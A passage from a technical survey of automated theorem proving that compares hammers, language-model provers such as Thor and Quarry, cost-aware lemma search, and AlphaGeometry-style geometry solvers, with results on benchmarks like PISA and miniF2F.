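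The choice of problems may also favor LEVER. The 80 problems come from those ranked 51st to 150th by how much NearAI's agent had spent on them in an earlier run, so they include some that are hard for that agent but not necessarily for others.

The search for the cheapest plan probably contributed little to this result. Jain and colleagues report that LEVER rarely rejected a sketch as too expensive, and that doing so did not always save money. One reason may be that every goal in the highest price range gets the same prior of $0.72. For a theorem in that range, LEVER rejects a sketch only if its lemmas add up to more than $1.33, for example because two of them are also in the highest range. In one problem with this prior, LEVER rejected a first sketch whose three lemmas added up to $1.54, kept a second priced at $0.91, and completed the proof for a total of $1.75.

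LEVER also uses its estimates to decide when to prove a lemma directly instead of decomposing it, so the estimates may help in other ways. Testing the search itself would require running the same system with depth-first search, which LEAP uses, and Jain and colleagues do not report such a test.

The estimates matter more when the user wants a particular kind of proof. LEVER can add a penalty for each unit of length, or for each library theorem from outside the problem's subject, and minimize the total. On 20 problems, it reduced references to other subjects by 42% compared with the proofs by NearAI's agent. Asking that agent to rewrite its finished proofs reduced them by 33% and cost about 50% more than LEVER. Rewriting shortened the proofs more than LEVER did, by 31% compared with 21%. This is probably because a finished proof is often easy to shorten, but avoiding another subject may require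 a different argument from the start.

### When to give up on a decomposition

A simpler rule can save money without a graph of alternatives. Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, study a prover that works on one decomposition at a time. It first tries to prove the theorem from the proposed lemmas, and then proves only the lemmas that this proof uses. Most such systems allow a fixed number of attempts at each target before they start again with a new decomposition. Here, the prover makes another attempt only if

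q − λc > 0

where q is the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds, c is its expected cost in tokens, and λ is the price the user puts on a token. If λ is one millionth and an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 1%.

The expected effort for a target is the average effort spent on earlier attempts at it. A small statistical model estimates the chance of success from the number of failed attempts, how similar those attempts are, and how varied Lean's error messages are. This takes almost no computing time, whereas LEVER needs a language model for its estimates.

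On 43 PutnamBench problems, the rule cut costs by an average of 28.2% compared with fixed limits, at the same solve rates. For example, the prover solved 43.7% of the problems with the rule and 44.0% with a fixed limit that cost about 40% more. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues simulated these runs by drawing on 64 stored attempts per problem, which let them repeat the test many times. Across 16 other splits of their 85 problems into training and test sets, the average saving was 24.1%.

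The rule accounts only for the next attempt. It does not estimate whether a new decomposition would be better, and a prover that gives up on one lemma discards the whole decomposition. Better predictions could save much more. In the same simulation, costs fell by 71.9% when the program was given the true chance of proving each target.

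## Language models and classical provers combined and compared

A language model can suggest a lemma that no fixed rule would produce, but a classical prover can derive 100,000 clauses in the time the model takes to write one line. Several systems therefore use both. In most of them, the model breaks a theorem into parts and a classical prover proves each part, as in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*.

### How a hammer works

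A hammer translates a proof assistant's goal for classical provers and brings the proof back. Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, call Isabelle's Sledgehammer the first hammer and still the most successful. It works in four steps:

1. **Select premises.** Tens of thousands of earlier facts are usually available. Sledgehammer keeps a few hundred, using filters such as MePo.
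2. **Translate.** It rewrites the goal and these facts in a simpler logic that classical provers can read.
3. **Search.** E, Vampire, Z3 and other provers work on the problem separately, by default for up to 30 seconds.
4. **Rebuild the proof.** Isabelle does not trust the external proof. Sledgehammer notes which facts it used and gives only those to one of Isabelle's own tactics, which looks for a proof again. With a handful of facts instead of hundreds, the tactic has much less to search.

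Lean's logic is harder to translate because a Lean type can depend on a value, as in "lists of length n", which most classical provers don't support. Zhu and colleagues built LeanHammer, which translates what it can for the prover Zipperposition and rebuilds the proofs with Duper, a weaker prover that runs inside Lean. Aesop, Lean's rule-based search, coordinates the work. At each goal it can use one of its own rules, apply a selected theorem directly, or call Zipperposition.

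For example, one theorem states that y is associated with gcd(x, y) exactly if y divides x. (Two elements are associated if each divides the other, like 3 and −3.) LeanHammer proves it as follows:

1. A small neural network selects 32 theorems. Zipperposition gets the first 16.
2. Aesop splits the statement into its two directions.
3. Zipperposition proves the first direction from the assumption and two of the 16 theorems. Duper then finds a proof from the same facts.
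4. Zipperposition fails on the second direction. Aesop applies the theorem ranked 18th, that two elements are associated if they divide each other. This leaves two goals.
5. Zipperposition and Duper close one of them, and a single library theorem closes the other.

To find where proof attempts fail, Zhu and colleagues ran the classical part without Aesop on 500 Mathlib theorems, giving it exactly the premises used in each human proof. It proved 33.1% of them. The translation failed for 21.7%, Zipperposition found no proof for 43.6%, and Duper failed to rebuild Zipperposition's proof for only 1.6%. Some of the theorems Zipperposition could not prove need induction or arithmetic, which it does not handle.

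In *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*, Bodingbauer and Kovács (2026) present Vampire-Hammer, which usually rebuilds proofs without a second search. Vampire records the substitution and the literals used in each inference, and the hammer turns each inference into a small Lean lemma. It uses the grind tactic for any step it cannot convert this way.

### Neural premise selection

LeanHammer's network has at most 82 million parameters and writes no text. It converts the goal and every available theorem into vectors, and selects the theorems whose vectors are most similar to the goal's. Zhu and colleagues compared it with other sources of premises on the same 500 theorems, this time with Aesop:

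| Source of premises | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| ReProver's network | 12.0% |
| No premises | 16.9% |
| MePo | 26.3% |
| LeanHammer's network | 30.1% |
| LeanHammer's network or MePo, in separate runs | 35.9% |
| The human proof | 41.0% |

LeanHammer performed worse with the premises ReProver selected than with no premises, presumably because Aesop spent time applying unhelpful theorems. ReProver's network is trained to select theorems for the next tactic, while a hammer needs theorems for the rest of the proof. MePo performed worse than LeanHammer's own network, as it did against the network in Reap, but with MePo's selections LeanHammer found some proofs that it missed with its own network.

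Better premises will not enable LeanHammer to prove hard theorems. Even when it was given the premises from the human proofs, almost all the theorems it proved had human proofs of one or two lines.

*Magnushammer* (Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network to select premises and skips the translation. It first retrieves 1,024 facts, and a slower model then re-ranks them by processing each one together with the goal. Magnushammer runs Isabelle's own tactics with the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 facts, for two seconds each. One of these tactics, smt, calls an SMT solver, so the method still uses some classical search.

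Magnushammer proved 59.5% of the theorems in PISA, a test set from Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, while Sledgehammer proved 38.3%. Magnushammer proved 30.6% when an ordinary keyword search replaced its neural network for ranking facts, so its improvement over Sledgehammer comes from the network's ranking and not from trying many tactics.

### Thor: a model that learns when to call the hammer

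*Thor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combined a language model with Sledgehammer because the model was bad at choosing premises. Only 1.9% of the model's steps that cited premises advanced the proof, compared with 28.2% of its other steps.

In Thor's training data, a marker that means "call the hammer" replaces every proof step that Sledgehammer could do, so the model learns when to use Sledgehammer but not which facts to cite. During a best-first search, Thor runs Sledgehammer whenever the model writes the marker. Thor proved 57.0% of the PISA theorems, while a version whose model also learned to cite the facts proved 55.4%.

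In one of Thor's proofs, about deleting the largest node of a balanced tree, the language model chose the induction and several simplifications, and Sledgehammer proved the rest. Mikuła and colleagues later replaced Sledgehammer with Magnushammer in Thor, which raised its success rate on the PISA benchmark to 71.0%.

### Quarry: choosing lemmas that a hammer can prove

Thor's model proposes one step at a time. Quarry, a system for Rocq by Zhang, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Planning to Hammer*, has the model propose lemmas instead:

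1. CoqHammer, a hammer for Rocq, tries the goal for up to 30 seconds.
2. If it fails, a language model writes up to eight decompositions. Each consists of some lemmas and a proof of the goal that uses them.
3. Rocq checks that the goal follows from the lemmas. Quarry drops decompositions that fail this check or merely repeat the goal.
4. A linear formula estimates how hard each remaining lemma would be for the hammer. It uses 28 features, such as the length of the goal and the number of assumptions.
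5. Quarry commits to the decomposition whose hardest lemma has the lowest score, and treats its lemmas as new goals, up to five levels deep. It does not go back to try another decomposition of the same goal.

One theorem in the tests states conditions under which removing a node from a graph leaves the maximum degree unchanged. CoqHammer could not prove it, and Rocq rejected all eight complete proofs that GPT-5.2 wrote. Quarry's model proposed four lemmas with difficulty scores of 0.12, 0.34, 0.38 and 0.51. The decomposition's score was therefore 0.51, which beat an alternative at 0.89. Quarry completed the proof with 12 goals in total.

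LEVER adds up the difficulty of a plan's lemmas, while Quarry uses only the difficulty of the hardest one, because a single lemma that the hammer can't prove makes the whole decomposition useless. In Quarry, the sum did only slightly worse than the maximum. Ranking by the average did no better than not ranking at all, since several easy lemmas can keep the average low even when another is impossible to prove.

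Most of the benefit comes from having several decompositions to check. On 100 theorems from a broad collection of Rocq projects, Quarry proved 38 with one decomposition per goal, 51 with eight in their original order, and 55 with eight ranked by difficulty. The four extra theorems proved with ranking could partly be due to chance, since these are single runs. In repeated runs with another model, the standard deviation was up to 1.5 percentage points.

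### Both families on the same problems

The tests of Thor and Quarry are also the clearest comparisons of classical provers and language models. Each ran a hammer alone, a language model alone, and a combination of the two on the same theorems:

| Problems | Hammer alone | Model alone | Solved by at least one | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISA (Isabelle) | 25.7% | 39.0% | 48.8% | 57.0% |
| MiniF2F test problems (Isabelle) | 10.4% | 24.2% | 27.5% | 29.9% |
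| 100 theorems from varied projects (Rocq) | 19% | 41% | 49% | 55% |
| 100 theorems about graphs (Rocq) | 22% | 23% | 40% | 52% |
| 58 program-verification problems (Rocq) | 0% | 9% | 9% | 16% |

In the first two rows, the combination is Thor, and the model is Thor's language model, which has 700 million parameters. The model was limited to 300 queries or 500 seconds per theorem on a machine with eight TPU cores. On PISA, Sledgehammer alone was limited to 120 seconds, and Isabelle could use up to 32 processor cores. In the other rows, "model alone" means Quarry using GPT-5.2 without CoqHammer, with a limit of ten minutes per theorem.

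The hammers and the models often solved different theorems. On the graph theorems, CoqHammer solved 22 and the model solved 23, but they had only five in common. On PISA, the model did better overall, but Sledgehammer proved about 16% of the theorems the model missed.

The combination always solved more than the two components did in separate runs. On PISA, at least 8.2% of the theorems were solved only by Thor. Many of these presumably need one or two steps that only the model finds, which leave goals that only the hammer can close. Some of the difference may be luck, since a second run of the model alone would probably also have found new proofs.

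When Quarry called CoqHammer at every goal, it proved 12 more graph theorems than the separate runs had. Quarry also did better than PALM, which combines a language model with premise retrieval and was the strongest of the other systems Zhang and colleagues tested. PALM solved 48%, 39% and 3% of the three Rocq sets.

In the largest recent test of classical methods in Lean, Bodingbauer and Kovács gave Vampire-Hammer and five other tactics or combinations, including Duper, Aesop and grind, ten seconds for each of 196,083 Mathlib theorems. They ran 64 copies of Lean in parallel on each two-processor machine and did not test a language model. Vampire-Hammer proved 96,289 theorems (49%), including 21,158 that none of the others proved. Together, the tools proved 124,854 (64%). It would be useful to know how many of the remaining 71,229 a current language model could prove, and how much compute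 it would need.

Comparisons on TPTP-style first-order problems are also hard to find. They would be useful because classical provers need no translation for these problems, and problems with meaningless symbol names would show how much language models depend on familiar words.

### Why these comparisons are not quite fair

A hammer's score depends heavily on who sets it up. Sledgehammer proved 25.7% of the PISA theorems in Thor's test but 38.3% in Magnushammer's. The second figure is close to the 39.0% that Thor's language model proved. On miniF2F, adding heuristics doubled Sledgehammer's score from 10.4% to 20.9%.

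Translation puts classical provers at a disadvantage. In LeanHammer's test with human premises, Zipperposition never received 21.7% of the theorems. It proved about 44% of the rest, so the hammer's overall score of 33.1% understates what the prover can do.

Other tests favor classical methods by giving them the premises from the human proof, which reveal much of the argument. When LeanHammer's network had to select the premises, the success rate of its classical part fell from 33.1% to 21.3%. Vampire-Hammer's 49% also relies on premises from human proofs, so users will probably see a lower rate until someone adds good premise selection.

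GPT-5.2 could have read many of the Rocq proofs during training, so Zhang and colleagues also used 58 problems translated from another programming language, with no known public Rocq proofs. When GPT-5.2 wrote whole proofs, it solved 45% and 31% of the two older sets but only 2% of the new one. CoqHammer, which cannot have memorized the proofs, also fell from 19% and 22% to 0%. The new problems are clearly harder, so GPT-5.2's drop is only weak evidence of memorization.

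Computing budgets are also unequal. Quarry could use ten minutes per theorem, while CoqHammer's limit was 30 seconds per goal. Magnushammer's developers tried to equalize the budgets but counted only the time spent on tactics, not the time the network took. More time would probably not help hammers close the gap, since they tend to find most of their proofs quickly.

The models in Thor's test are also old. Goedel-Architect has since solved 99.2% of miniF2F in Lean, far more than any hammer. Language models clearly outperform hammers on competition problems if cost does not matter. For the small gaps in an ordinary proof, a hammer that takes a few seconds on a normal processor is still a sensible first choice.

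### AlphaGeometry's deduction graph

Olympiad geometry allows a neater division of labor. Once a figure has a fixed set of points, a program can derive every fact its rules allow and then stop. Deciding which points to add is the hard part, because there are infinitely many possibilities.

AlphaGeometry, the Google DeepMind system described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, uses a language model only for this decision:

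1. A symbolic engine applies geometric rules to the known facts and solves equations between angles, ratios and distances. It continues until it proves the goal or finds nothing new.
2. If the engine is stuck, the language model proposes an auxiliary point.
3. The engine derives the consequences of the larger figure, and the process repeats.

Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC and the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The model might add D, the midpoint of BC. The engine then finds that the triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles at B and C are equal.

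The engine stores its facts in a deduction graph and, when it reaches the goal, traces the proof back through the graph, as a saturation prover does. It does not use the goal to choose what to derive. Deriving facts this way would be hopeless in a large library, but it is practical in geometry because the figure is small.

The graph also supplies training data. Ju and Dong describe how AlphaGeometry's developers generated random figures, derived their consequences, and traced facts back to minimal proofs. If a proof uses a point that the statement does not need, that point becomes an example of a useful auxiliary construction. The developers trained the model on 100 million synthetic examples, without human proofs.

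On a benchmark of 30 IMO problems, AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine alone solved 14. It solved 18 when hand-written rules added points to the diagram, and 25 when the language model added them instead. With less than 2% of the search budget, the engine and language model together still solved 21.

### AlphaGeometry 2

AlphaGeometry 2, by Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. The first version had solved 54%. Four main changes contributed:

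- **A richer language.** The first version could express only 66% of the problems, and the second can express 88%. It now covers moving points and linear equations between distances, for example.
- **A faster engine.** The time to derive everything for a set of 25 hard problems fell from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4 seconds.
- **A better model.** It uses Gemini's architecture and trained on more than ten times as much data.
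- **Shared search trees.** Several searches run in parallel with different strategies for adding points, and they exchange the facts they find. A fact about the original figure remains true whichever points a search adds, so the other searches can use it too.

The new engine can also handle two names for the same point. To prove that the intersection X of lines a and b lies on a circle, the model can add a point X′ where line a meets the circle. If the engine proves that X′ also lies on b, then X and X′ are the same point, so X lies on the circle. This can be much easier than a direct proof.

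The percentages are out of 50 problems. The first version solved 27 of the 33 it could express, and the second solved 42 of 44. At most 11 of the 15 additional solutions can be for problems the old language could not express, so at least four must come from better deduction, search or suggestions.

### Does geometry need a language model?

Later results on the 30-problem benchmark suggest that AlphaGeometry's model was less essential than it first seemed:

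| Method | Language model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method with other symbolic methods | No | 21 |
| HAGeo's engine with random points | No | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry combined with Wu's method | Yes | 27 |
| HAGeo with heuristic points | No | 28 |
| TongGeometry | Yes | 30 |

Wu's method translates a figure into polynomial equations and checks whether the goal follows by algebra. AlphaGeometry's developers had reported that the method solved only ten problems. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) obtained a much stronger baseline with it. This again shows how much a comparison depends on how carefully the classical baseline is prepared.

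HAGeo, from *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), uses no language model. It adds points that often have useful properties, such as midpoints, reflections and intersections of lines with circles. Even when it chose points at random, it matched AlphaGeometry. A strong, fast engine can evidently make up for poor suggestions by trying more of them. However, the two systems use different engines, so the result does not show that random points are as good as those suggested by AlphaGeometry's language model.

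HAGeo's developers also had an IMO gold medalist check the proofs by hand, because they suspected errors in AlphaGeometry's code had produced some faulty proofs. Unlike Lean, a geometry engine does not automatically check its proofs with a kernel.

TongGeometry, from *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), solved all 30 benchmark problems with a policy and a value model. On 32 processor cores and one graphics card, the policy alone solved 28, all but the two hardest, so adding the value model improved the result by 7.1%. On a larger set of 225 problems, the improvement was only 3.4%.

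### The search methods side by side

The table compares the main families. The compute figures are rough and come from different machines, so only large differences are meaningful. "Complete" means complete under typical settings, given unlimited time and memory.

| Family | What it stores | How it chooses the next move | What it discards | Complete? | Cost of a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation provers | Active and passive clauses | Age, weight or a learned score | Redundant clauses; sometimes heavy or late ones | Yes, with fair selection and only safe pruning | About 10 microseconds per clause in E |
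| Connection provers | One tableau and its untried alternatives | Depth-first with a rising limit, or tree search | Repeated literals; sometimes untried alternatives | Yes, with full backtracking | Microseconds |
| SAT solvers | Assignments, implication graph, learned clauses | Propagation, then the most active symbol | Assignments that violate a learned clause | Yes, and the search always ends | Microseconds or less |
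| Best-first tactic search | Tree or graph of proof states | Probability of the path, or a value function | Failed tactics and everything the model did not propose | No | Seconds per expansion |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Tree or graph with visit counts and values | Average value plus an exploration bonus | Failed tactics; it may ask for new ones later | No | About half a second of Lean time per tactic in Reap |
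| Whole-proof generation and repair | Drafts and error messages, sometimes a ranked population | New samples, or repair of a promising draft | Rejected or low-ranked drafts | No | Thousands of tokens per draft |
| Lemma search | Lemma pool, blueprint or AND/OR graph | Depth-first, by estimated cost, or by revising the plan | False lemmas and invalid or circular plans | No | One or more model conversations per lemma; about $1 per problem in LEVER |
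| Hammers | Selected premises and the classical provers' clauses | Premise ranking, then classical search | Unselected premises and whatever the translation loses | No | Usually seconds per goal |
| AlphaGeometry | Deduction graph for each figure | All deductions first, then a point from the model | Auxiliary points that the model does not propose | No; only the deductions for a fixed figure are exhaustive | One model call and usually seconds of deduction |
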